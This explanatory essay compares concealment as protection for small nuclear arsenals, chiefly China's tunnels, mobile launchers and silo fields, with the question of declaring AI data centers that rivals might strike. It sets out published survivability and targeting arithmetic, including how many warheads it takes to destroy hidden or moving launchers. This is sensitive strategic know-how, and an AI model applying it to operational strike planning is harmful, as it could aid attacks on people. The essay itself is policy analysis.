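# Concealment as protection for small nuclear arsenals and for AI data centers

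## What concealment protects and why weaker states depend on it

In military strategy, concealment means keeping a rival from knowing where things are, how many there are or what they are for. States with small nuclear arsenals rely on it more than states with large ones, and some have spent heavily on it. China, for example, keeps part of its missile force in tunnels. In a declaration, a state formally discloses what it holds, where it keeps it or how it uses it, so that others can check whether it is honouring an agreement. Declarations conflict with concealment because information that proves compliance can also help a rival attack. This problem is usually called the transparency-security trade-off.

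When a stronger power asks a weaker state to declare its sites and stocks, the weaker state has to judge whether agreeing would expose it to an attack that its rival could not otherwise carry out, or would not think worth the risk. This question is decades old for nuclear weapons, but for artificial intelligence it dates from 2025, when some strategists proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its AI projects, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If governments may strike the data centers where companies build AI systems, a rival could use a list of those centers to choose targets. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) mentions an actual strike, by an Iranian drone on a data center belonging to Amazon's cloud business, and public threats by Iran's military against other AI sites, including one in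 the United Arab Emirates.

As far as the public record shows, Washington has not yet made such a request to Beijing. In November 2026 the two governments were discussing how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). An emergency channel for reporting serious incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was not yet working. Neither measure would require anyone to list a data center. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other authors, explores how far the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. Any such scheme raises the question of what each side must reveal.

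### What is left after an attack

Much of the reasoning about exposure to attack goes back to Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the belief that two states with nuclear weapons automatically deter each other. According to The Defense Post (2024), the paper became "an instant sensation" when it appeared as an article in January 1959.

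Counterforce means targeting an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a force is left after an attack to do its job, which for a nuclear force is to retaliate. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote. Comparing the number of bombers two countries have is therefore the wrong way to measure deterrence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary published in February 1959, made the same point, that deterrence rests not "on what we have, but on what we would have left".

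Wohlstetter's best example concerns a small force. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never leave the ground. Even with the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. The figure is plausible because ten thousand missiles against ten shelters is a thousand per shelter, so each missile needs only about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its shelter to reduce the bomber's chance of survival to one in a million.

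Survival was only one of six obstacles that Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force must overcome. The force had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses, and destroy its targets even if the enemy had built shelters. Failure at any one of these would make retaliation fail. A couple of surviving weapons may not be enough to overcome the last obstacle. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that the retaliating state would need about 60 if the city had good blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. Few cities have ever had such shelters, so the higher figures are an outer limit, but a state that relies on retaliation still needs more surviving weapons than the bare minimum.

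### Five ways to survive

A state can try to protect its nuclear force by making it large, hardening it, moving it, hiding it, or firing it before an attack lands. Wohlstetter thought no single measure would be enough, and each has drawbacks that affect large and small states differently.

Building more weapons is the simplest way to protect an arsenal, and the most expensive. In Wohlstetter's example, a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a single enemy missile costing about $16 million might destroy it if nothing else protected it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better. A rich state can afford to spend at that disadvantage for a while, but a poor one can't.

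Hardening means building something to withstand an attack even when its location is known, as with a missile silo of reinforced concrete. It worked well while missiles were inaccurate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017. The table applies those two figures to a large and a small force, with two warheads aimed at every silo. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows every silo's location and that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others.

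| Silos | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Warheads used | Average number of silos left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 400 | 166 | practically zero |
| 20 | 9% | 40 | 17 | practically zero |
| 200 | 90% | 400 | 2 | 13% |
| 20 | 90% | 40 | 0.2 | 82% |

Both forces were safe against the old warheads. Both lose 99 percent of their silos on average against the accurate ones, but the larger force will probably have something left to fire and the smaller one probably will not. The attacker also uses a tenth as many warheads on the smaller force. A real attack would be less predictable, since one faulty assumption about a missile's guidance could cause every shot to fail, but the difference between the two forces would remain.

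A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a missile, can leave its base so the missile is not where an attacker expects it. But the launcher has to move to provide this protection, and forces usually move less than people suppose. The public record showed that each American strategic bomber flew about 31 hours a month, or roughly 4 percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Yet Wohlstetter noted a widespread impression that a third of the bombers were in the air at any time, ready for combat. Moving weapons also raises the risk of accidents and makes it harder to get orders through.

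Launching on warning means firing when radars or satellites report an incoming attack, before the warheads land. It costs less than a second arsenal but is dangerous. Commanders can launch bombers and call them back, but Wohlstetter pointed out that nobody could reliably recall a missile, so leaders would wait for much clearer evidence before firing one. A state close to its rival, or within reach of the rival's submarines, may not have time to wait.

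Concealment is especially useful to a small state. If an attacker knows the position of 15 of a rival's 20 missiles, the other five survive however accurate the attacker's warheads are. Five more missiles would hardly matter to a state with a thousand, which could lose nine in ten and still fire a hundred, but they are the smaller state's entire second strike. Concealment and mobility often go together, and Lieber and Press treat them as one strategy, but a mobile launcher that the rival can follow is not concealed.

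A state that relies on concealment cannot easily tell when the concealment has failed. Both sides can calculate that a new warhead could destroy a silo, but a hiding place that the enemy has discovered looks the same to its owner as before. Wohlstetter warned his American readers not "to confuse our uncertainty with his". He had a secretive attacker in mind, and thought a closed society could hide the size and position of its forces much better than a democracy could. But the warning also applies to a defender who hides, because deterrence then depends on the attacker's doubt, which the defender can only guess at.

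Lieber and Press expect more accurate weapons and better sensors to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states. They also expect weaker states to resist arms reductions, because each missile a state gives up leaves its rival with one fewer target. By the same reasoning, a small state that publishes the positions of its missiles gives up concealment, the only protection that accurate warheads had not already taken away, unless its rival already knew the positions.

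### Compute, data centers and model weights

Modern AI systems run on compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a center that draws 100 megawatts, which is large but no longer enough for the most ambitious projects. They estimate that such a center takes about two years in the United States from approval to running chips, and value it at roughly $10 billion over its life. Most of the money goes to the chips and servers, not the building.

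The chips are used for both training and inference. In training, they process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can often do either. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, puts the 2025 split at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at roughly half for research and training and half for inference. A rival that counts the chips therefore can't tell how they are used, which may be what it most wants to know.

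A compute stock is the total number of AI chips a state or company holds. Because chips differ in power, analysts convert that number to a common unit, the output of one Nvidia H100. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts Nvidia's newer B200 chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's 910C as about 0.76. A declaration of "1,000 chips" could therefore mean about 2,500 H100-equivalents or about 760.

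Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which can be copied like any other file. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most Chinese developers release the weights of their best models for anyone to download. Those weights would survive the destruction of a data center, but its chips would not. The comparison with missiles is awkward here because a much larger share of the chips would have to survive to do their job. Five missiles out of 20 may be enough to deter, because the threat of retaliation does not require a full arsenal. A quarter of a data center's chips can keep some services going, but it will not keep a state level with a rival that still has all of its own.

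### Which state trails in AI

By the measures now available, China is the trailing power, meaning the weaker of two rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute that has reached users worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself.

Other counts give a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign clouds, and 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. Smuggling alone makes a precise count impossible. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of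 the country's compute. An honest declaration of China's compute stock would have to include these chips, so it would reveal to a rival a number that Epoch AI can only estimate within a wide range.

The gap in finished models is smaller. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well on tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* says that evaluations over the past year consistently show Chinese models behind, although American commentary keeps describing them as catching up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending export controls, so his estimate deserves some discount, but the independent counts also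 put China behind.

China has models close enough to the leading ones to worry a rival, but far fewer chips to absorb a loss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, so a declared stock of chips would need frequent revision to stay useful.

### The steps of the judgment

An adviser who receives a request to declare can work through it in this order.

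1. Estimate what would survive an attack as things stand. For missiles, that means putting numbers on how many the rival would miss.
2. Ask what the rival can find with the sensors it has, because the estimate of survivors rests on that.
3. Work out what a successful attack would achieve. Destroying a missile removes a threat, while destroying a data center may only delay a project.
4. Establish how much AI computing power a state could hide, bury or disperse if it tried, and at what cost.
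5. Measure what a declaration would add to what the rival already knows. The address of a building that satellites photograph every week adds little, and an exact count of the chips inside may add a good deal.
6. Check the record of states that declared sensitive sites, and look for cases in which an attacker made use of the declaration.
7. Decide how to design the declaration: what to state, in how much detail, to whom and how soon, so that it proves compliance and gives away as little targeting information as possible.

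## Estimating how many hidden missiles would survive an attack

An adviser can estimate how many missiles would survive an attack with two short calculations. The first estimates how many launchers survive if the attacker has a given chance of destroying each one. The second gives the number of warheads the attacker needs to destroy a mobile launcher that has moved since a satellite or aircraft last saw it. Both depend on an assumption about how well the attacker can see the launchers, and they are mainly useful for showing how much the answer changes with that assumption. China is the best test case because it hid a small missile force for decades, and Chinese and American scholars have publicly debated how much of it would survive.

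### Counting the survivors

Suppose a state has N launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability q. On average, N × (1 − q) launchers survive. If the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is q^N. For q = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Launchers | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 28% |
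| 20 | 2 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% |

An attacker would struggle to achieve a 90 percent chance of destroying a hidden launcher. It would have to find the launcher, track it until a warhead arrives and then destroy it, succeeding about 96.5 percent of the time at each step.

The formula also gives the number of launchers a state needs to keep the chance of losing all of them below 1 percent. It needs 21 if q is 0.8, 44 if q is 0.9, 90 if q is 0.95 and 459 if q is 0.99. If a disclosure raised q from 0.9 to 0.95, the state would therefore have to roughly double its arsenal to stay as safe as before.

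Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, held that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, discusses this rule of thumb in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). To be 95 percent sure that nothing survives, an attacker needs a 99.7 percent chance of destroying each launcher in a force of 20, and a 99.95 percent chance in a force of 100. So a force that would probably lose almost all its launchers might still deter an attack, if the attacker's leaders think as Healey did.

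The number of surviving missiles a state needs depends on what it wants them to do. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who asked whether the United States should try to keep its ability to disarm China, think the expected loss of even one city would deter American leaders from nearly any action. But leaders who believed that China was about to launch anyway might strike first to reduce the damage. To make such a strike pointless, they estimate, China would need enough surviving missiles to deliver somewhere between ten medium-sized warheads, on ten cities, and the equivalent of 40 megatons, which would kill about a fifth of the American population. If q, the chance that an attack destroys a given launcher, is 0.9 and each missile carries one warhead, a state needs 100 launchers to have ten left on average, and its chance of keeping at least ten is only slightly better than even.

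The weak point of this estimate is the assumption behind the table's 0.003 percent, that the attacker has to succeed in 100 independent attempts. In peacetime, mobile launchers usually sit together in garrisons. If 100 launchers are in ten garrisons and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each garrison, the chance that nothing survives is 35 percent. The N in the formula should be the number of separate hiding places, which may be far smaller than the number of launchers.

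Launchers that sit far apart can still share a weakness. If every crew follows the same radio procedure or uses the same camouflage, an attacker who learns to recognise it can find them all. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the attacker can do this and destroys each launcher with probability q = 0.99, and a 20 percent chance that the method fails and q is only 0.54. The average q is still 0.9, and an average of ten launchers out of 100 survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 percent to 29 percent. For 20 launchers it rises from 12 percent to 65 percent.

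In the fifth of cases that go badly for the attacker, the same attacker would leave about 46 of 100 launchers intact, so shared weaknesses make the outcome more extreme in both directions. This should not reassure the defender much, because the attacker may know which case it is in and the defender does not. A small state therefore gains more from hiding part of its force in a second, different way than from adding launchers hidden in the same way as the rest.

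### Searching for a launcher that has moved

The second calculation applies when the attacker has seen a mobile launcher and then lost it. If the launcher drives at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, it can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. The attacker can still try a barrage, spreading warheads over that whole circle. If each warhead destroys a launcher within a lethal radius R, the number needed is the area of the circle divided by the area one warhead covers, or about (vt/R)².

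The table uses a launcher speed v of 40 kilometres an hour and an illustrative lethal radius R of 3 kilometres. Its last column covers a launcher that has to stay on a single road, so the attacker has to cover only a line and needs only about vt/R warheads.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance covered | Warheads needed if it can drive in any direction | Warheads needed if it must stay on one road |
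|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 44 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 178 | 13 to 14 |

The numbers in the third column are a little low. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so covering the whole area takes at least a fifth more warheads. The numbers also depend heavily on R, which varies with the power of the warhead and the strength of the launcher. Halving R quadruples the number of warheads needed.

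The difference between the last two columns matters for China. The truck that carries its DF-31A intercontinental missile is the largest vehicle found on Chinese roads. Glaser and Fetter thought this truck was almost certainly confined to paved roads at modest speeds, with little room to turn. They estimated that a few to a dozen American warheads would probably destroy one that a sensor had spotted on a highway, which is close to the single-road column. On their figures, destroying all 25 of the DF-31As that China had in 2015 would take as few as 25 weapons if the launchers were stationary at locations the Americans knew, and between 100 and 300 if they were moving along predictable roads. If the launchers could drive in any direction for half an hour, destroying all 25 would take about 1,100 warheads, or 44 each. Glaser and Fetter doubted that China's launchers could move so freely, because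 that would require vehicles that could leave the road or a dense network of suitable roads.

All this assumes that the attacker has seen the launcher. The relevant period runs from the last sighting until the warheads land, so it includes the time needed to interpret an image, give an order and fly the missile. A state can lengthen this period by hiding its launchers between moves. Wu describes Chinese crews who stop and cover their launchers when warned that a satellite is about to pass. But stopping can be risky, because a launcher that stays in one place for more than 30 minutes after the Americans have located it would be easy to destroy, according to Glaser and Fetter.

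Moving missiles also draws attention to them. A launch unit for the DF-21, an older medium-range Chinese missile, has six vehicles, including separate trucks for power, aiming and inspection. Moving the missiles at night or among decoys helps conceal them, as does having a destination hidden from satellites.

### China's tunnels

In December 2009 a Chinese military newspaper reported that the Second Artillery, then the army's strategic missile force, was building a tunnel system in the mountains of northern China. Chinese media called it the "Underground Great Wall". Hsiao (2009) writes in *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence* that it reportedly ran for about 5,000 kilometres, and that crews could move missiles through it by rail car or heavy truck and prepare them for launch out of sight. A Chinese army newspaper had already reported in 1995 that tens of thousands of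 army engineers had finished a ten-year project with the same name. All of these figures come from Chinese sources.

In the Belfer Center's *China's Underground Great Wall* (2012), Hui Zhang, a nuclear weapons researcher at Harvard, explains the length of the tunnels by comparing the missiles inside them with missile submarines. A submarine survives because it can be anywhere in a huge ocean, and the size of the ocean is unrelated to the number of warheads on board. In Zhang's account, the tunnels play the same role as the ocean. Crews move a small number of missiles around inside them, so an attacker who knows the tunnels exist still doesn't know which stretch to hit. Zhang calls the result a "subterranean ballistic missile".

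Under the barrage formula, longer tunnels take more warheads to destroy. Even if one warhead could collapse 6 kilometres of tunnel, a high estimate for tunnels hundreds of metres deep, destroying 5,000 kilometres would take more than 800 warheads. Zhang reasons that China could have built many more missiles but chose instead to bury the few it had. He also thinks that Beijing publicised the tunnels on purpose, so that rivals would know it could hit back. If so, China revealed that the tunnels existed but kept their contents secret.

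### The claim of 3,000 warheads

Secrecy about the tunnels' contents soon led to a dispute. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and his students finished a three-year study suggesting that the tunnels could hold as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most estimates at the time were below 300. Karber reasoned that nobody would dig such long tunnels for so few weapons, and that more tunnels therefore meant more warheads.

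Zhang replied that this would be sensible if the tunnels were warehouses, but that they were mainly a launch base. In *The "Underground Great Wall"* (2011), James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, compared the tunnels with the plan President Carter approved in 1979 to build 4,600 shelters to hide 200 MX missiles. So American planners had also thought a large building programme reasonable for a small force.

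Acton also criticised the warhead estimates in circulation. *The Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of Karber's work had mentioned a figure of 2,350 Chinese warheads. Acton pointed out that the analyst Jeffrey Lewis had traced this figure in 2004 to an online essay by a student in Singapore, who had relied on bogus intelligence. Another method in the coverage took a 1960s American forecast of how many warheads China would have in 1973 and assumed that the arsenal had grown at a constant rate since.

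Wu objected that China had too little fissile material for 3,000 warheads. By the estimates he used, China had about 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. If a thermonuclear warhead takes 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium, the plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. Allowing for a reserve of material, he estimated the arsenal at 200 to 300 warheads. On the same assumptions, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tons of plutonium, almost seven times the estimated stock.

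Wu's argument is the most convincing of the three because it does not depend on guessing China's intentions, although it does depend on an accurate estimate of the plutonium stock. China now has about 600 warheads, which would take 2.4 tons of plutonium at 4 kilograms each. Either its warheads use less than Wu assumed, or the stock was larger than estimated or has grown since. Even with an error of that size, China would have had far too little plutonium for the number of warheads Karber suggested. Fifteen years after Karber's estimate, and after the fastest build-up in China's history, the arsenal is about a fifth of what he thought the tunnels might already hold.

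### What tunnels do not protect

The comparison with submarines fails because a missile in a tunnel has to come out through one of a limited number of fixed openings, while a submarine can launch from wherever it is. Wu noted that an attacker could trap the missiles by hitting the entrances, without destroying the tunnel. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the United States has already shown that it can deny access to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons.

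Once the launcher is outside, the barrage calculation applies to it as to any other mobile launcher. How long it stays exposed depends partly on where it can fire from. Wu wrote in 2013 that Chinese missiles could be launched only from sites that the army had surveyed in advance, so an attacker who found all of those sites would not need to find the missiles. Glaser and Fetter thought it highly likely that satellite navigation had removed this limit for the DF-31A, though with a somewhat longer preparation time.

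A missile that survives in a tunnel also can't be used to retaliate until it has a warhead. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime and joined them only at higher levels of alert, which guards against accidents and unauthorised launches. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that China had about 34 warheads on launchers as of January 2026. It counts 601 warheads assigned to operational forces, so more than nine in ten were probably in storage. This arrangement relies on what Wu calls strategic warning, meaning signs of a rival's preparations to attack that come early enough for crews to fetch the warheads and disperse. In a surprise attack, the crews might not have time.

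The last gap is communications, since a surviving crew needs an order before it can fire. Glaser and Fetter write that a state can address this by protecting its leaders and their communication links, giving commanders advance authority to launch, or preparing to fire on warning. They judge that none of these would be easy for China. Giving advance authority would conflict with the tight political control that Chinese leaders have always put first.

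### Wu Riqiang's model

A missile can be lost at many steps between garrison and launch, so an estimate of survivors has to account for all of them. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (*International Security*, 2020) does this for China. It uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine three hypothetical attacks, one by the Soviet Union in 1984 and two by the United States in 2000 and 2010.

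The main inputs are the number and type of Chinese missiles, their state of alert, the accuracy of the attacker's warheads, the hardness of the silos and the probability that the attacker detects mobile launchers. In the model, China moves its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground forward sites during a crisis, and the attacker has several opportunities to detect them with satellites and other sensors. The q in the survival formula is therefore the product of several probabilities, and it depends on how much warning China receives.

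Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in the past and remained so. His 2013 definition of "assured" is strict, requiring that some weapons survive and be usable even after a surprise attack, with no warning and the force at its normal level of readiness. His result contradicts Zhang, who thought the tunnels had given China a reliable second strike by the mid-1990s. Zhang relies on the depth of the tunnels, while Wu also models what can happen to the missiles before they go in and after they come out.

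Wu argues that Chinese leaders set a very low bar for deterrence and were satisfied with "first-strike uncertainty", the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation despite striking first. He therefore did not conclude that China had been defenceless. In the survival formula this probability is 1 − q^N. It must be high enough to frighten the attacker but need not be close to 100 percent, and Wu gives no exact threshold. He infers from the historical record that China's rivals took its retaliation seriously once it had missiles that could reach them and some ability to move and hide those missiles, and that they usually assumed a deployed missile would work. A 2019 summary of the model published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, adds Wu's forecast that the United States is highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level,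 given China's money and technology.

CSIS has since run the model again for China's forces in 2025 and for a notional force in 2035. It estimates that no Chinese silo would survive an American first strike today, and that no more than two or three missiles in silos would survive in 2035, even if China had loaded its new silos and kept the warheads on the missiles. Very few mobile missiles would survive a peacetime attack. More would survive if China's forces were on high alert, but a strike in the 2030s could still cut a much larger Chinese force to at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads.

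Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons would be devastating and well above Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold of ten cities. But surviving warheads must still get past missile defences, and CSIS notes that 30 is within the range that advocates of a stronger American shield want to be able to intercept. If the shield stopped half of them, 15 would arrive, and if it stopped four in five, six would, leaving China below the threshold.

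These results are an estimate of what an attacker could do if much went right for it. They assume that American sensors keep improving, and they leave out several constraints that CSIS describes, such as the need to hold back about half of the American arsenal in case of a war with Russia. Glaser and Fetter were more optimistic for China. They judged that its mobile missiles would probably be highly survivable if crews took them into the field early in a crisis with their warheads, could fire from unprepared sites and were careful to avoid detection. In both analyses, the result depends more on how China operates its launchers than on how many it has, and mobile launchers gain little protection if they stay in their garrisons.

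### Silo fields that anyone can see

China used to hide its silos as well. It camouflaged the roughly 20 that held its DF-5 missiles and reportedly built decoys, and in 2013 Wu wrote that Chinese silos were invisible on Google Earth. The concealment probably did not help much. Glaser and Fetter considered it highly likely that American intelligence had found all of the operational silos. They estimated that, if it had, a first strike would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying every missile in them. With 20 silos, that implies a q of 97 to 99.7 percent for each.

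In 2021 several private research groups found three large new silo fields in China on commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, one of those groups, says the fields can hold up to 320 launchers for solid-fuel missiles. China is also more than doubling its silos for the liquid-fuel DF-5, to about 50 according to the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military. The construction was surprising because China had relied on concealment. These silos are too large and numerous to hide, and modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy them.

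Some American analysts first read the fields as a shell game, in which a state moves a few missiles among many silos and the attacker has to hit every silo because it does not know which are loaded. The silos' locations are public, and only their contents are hidden. Suppose 100 missiles are hidden among the 320 silos, and two warheads together have a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker who knows which silos are loaded needs 200 warheads to target them all, while one who does not know needs 640. If the second attacker fires only 200 warheads, two at each of 100 silos picked at random, about 69 missiles survive.

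Concealment protects missiles only by using up the attacker's warheads, because an attacker willing to use all 640 would leave one missile on average. But 640 warheads is a large number even for the United States. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, let the United States and Russia each deploy 1,550 strategic warheads. If the United States held half of those back for Russia, it would have 775 for China. Aiming two at each of China's 370 silos would take 740, leaving only 35 for the mobile missiles.

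Recent evidence fits a pure shell game less well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon judged in its 2025 report that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the solid-fuel silos. The previous year's report had said only that China had loaded some. Kristensen and colleagues think that China has probably produced, or is producing, dozens of warheads beyond the 601 to arm additional launchers, including the new silos. China may therefore intend to fill most of the fields eventually. Until it does, uncertainty about which silos are loaded affects an attacker the same way whether or not Beijing planned it, provided that American sensors cannot detect the missiles being loaded.

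China may have built the fields for reasons that don't involve a shell game. It may want to launch its silo missiles on warning, although CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that China wants a secure second strike so that the United States cannot coerce it, especially over Taiwan. These motives are compatible, and CSIS thinks China's nuclear behaviour has several drivers, some of which conflict.

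The US Department of Defense expects China's arsenal to keep growing, reaching 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. The projected maximum for 2035 is 1,500, which according to Breaking Defense (2025) would be about a third of the total that either Russia or the United States had in 2025.

### What secrecy about numbers costs

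The survival formula treats N as known, so it leaves out the protection a defender gains by keeping the size of its force secret. An attacker that has located 20 launchers cannot be sure it has found them all. If it believes there is a 30 percent chance that five more exist, it can expect at most a 70 percent chance of destroying the whole force, however accurate its warheads are. If the defender declares a total of 20 and the attacker believes it, that doubt disappears. A declared total can therefore help an attacker even when it reveals no locations.

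Wu thinks that such uncertainty makes both sides safer, because each tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while seeing its own weaknesses clearly, and so holds back. Some in China's military have come to a similar view. Liu reports in *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (*South China Morning Post*) that Wang Xiangsui, a former senior colonel, told a closed meeting that American planners considering a nuclear strike on China faced "increasing uncertainties" because of its tunnels and other defences.

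But a rival who overestimates a force may also prepare for the force it imagines. After China revealed 5,000 kilometres of tunnel and nothing about what was inside, Karber's figure of 3,000 reached a major newspaper, though it was about ten times too high. Hsiao had warned two years earlier that China's secrecy about the size and make-up of its stockpile could make its neighbours more worried, even if a more secure force ought to make everyone calmer. The silo fields create a similar problem. An American planner who cannot tell which of the 320 silos hold missiles has a reason to ask for 640 warheads, whether 100 or 300 of the silos are loaded.

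The weaker side can then be drawn into a race it wanted to avoid. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) surveys Chinese strategists who argue that if the stronger side develops forces that threaten the weaker side's second strike, the weaker side has to upgrade, and an arms race follows. Something like this seems to have happened. Wu put the Chinese arsenal at about 240 warheads in 2013, and it has since grown to at least two and a half times that size. In 2025 the Pentagon was exploring options for its own nuclear build-up, Breaking Defense reported.

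It is hard to say how much of this results from secrecy. China's missiles and silos are visible from space, and Washington would have reacted to them even if it had known the exact number. American missile defences and accurate warheads gave Beijing reasons to build regardless of how many weapons Americans thought it had. In 2012 Zhang expected missile defence to be the main reason for China to expand, and he urged Washington to limit its defences and accept mutual deterrence. He thought that if the United States and Russia made deeper cuts, China would have to promise them a low cap of perhaps 200 warheads. China has since far exceeded that number.

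Vague policy carries a related risk. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) found that China allowed some ambiguity about its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, in order to discourage a conventional attack on its missiles without the expense of a much larger arsenal. They warned that this could make nuclear use in a crisis more likely, because American leaders might not see the danger the same way Chinese leaders do.

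## Judging whether mobile missiles can be found

The survival calculations depend on q, the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher, and historical cases suggest very different values for it. In 1991 allied aircraft hunted Iraqi missile launchers for more than a month, and nobody could confirm afterwards that they had destroyed a single mobile one. During the Cold War, however, the US Navy followed some Soviet missile submarines for entire patrols. People who think mobile missiles are safe usually cite the Iraqi case, and people who doubt it cite the submarines. An adviser estimating q for a given state has to judge which case that state resembles more.

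### The steps of a search

A searcher first has to detect something, such as a radio signal or a vehicle in a satellite image. The searcher then has to identify it as a launcher and not a fuel truck or a decoy, track it until a weapon can reach it, and hit it. A launcher survives if the searcher fails at any of these four steps, so the overall chance of destroying it is the product of the chances of success at each step. A searcher who succeeds 80 percent of the time at each step destroys only 41 percent of the launchers. At 95 percent, the figure is 81 percent. To destroy 99 percent, the searcher has to succeed about 99.75 percent of the time at every step.

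Tracking is the hardest step because a launcher can move far in little time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, an Iraqi launcher could be five miles from its launch site within ten minutes, which left a pilot with 78 square miles to search. A satellite that passes overhead every few hours may detect a launcher, but it can't follow it.

An attacker can make up for poor tracking with a bigger explosion. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, compare the largest American conventional bomb, with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the smallest American nuclear weapon, at about 300 tons. The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its explosive energy, so the nuclear weapon covers roughly 15 to 20 times the area. Conventional campaigns therefore show a good deal about how well a searcher can detect and identify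 launchers, but they understate how well a nuclear attacker could destroy launchers whose positions it knows only approximately.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, short-range ballistic missiles of Soviet design, from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American intelligence did not know how many launchers Iraq had or where they were. Postwar analysts put the number at about 36, plus an unknown number of decoys. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous military blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, takes these figures from the US Air Force's study of the campaign and a later paper by Colonel Mark Kipphut.

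A test flight before the war gave American planners some warning of the difficulty. Crews had less than a 50 percent chance of finding a launcher even when they had its exact coordinates, and finding one was almost impossible when the missile lay flat on the truck.

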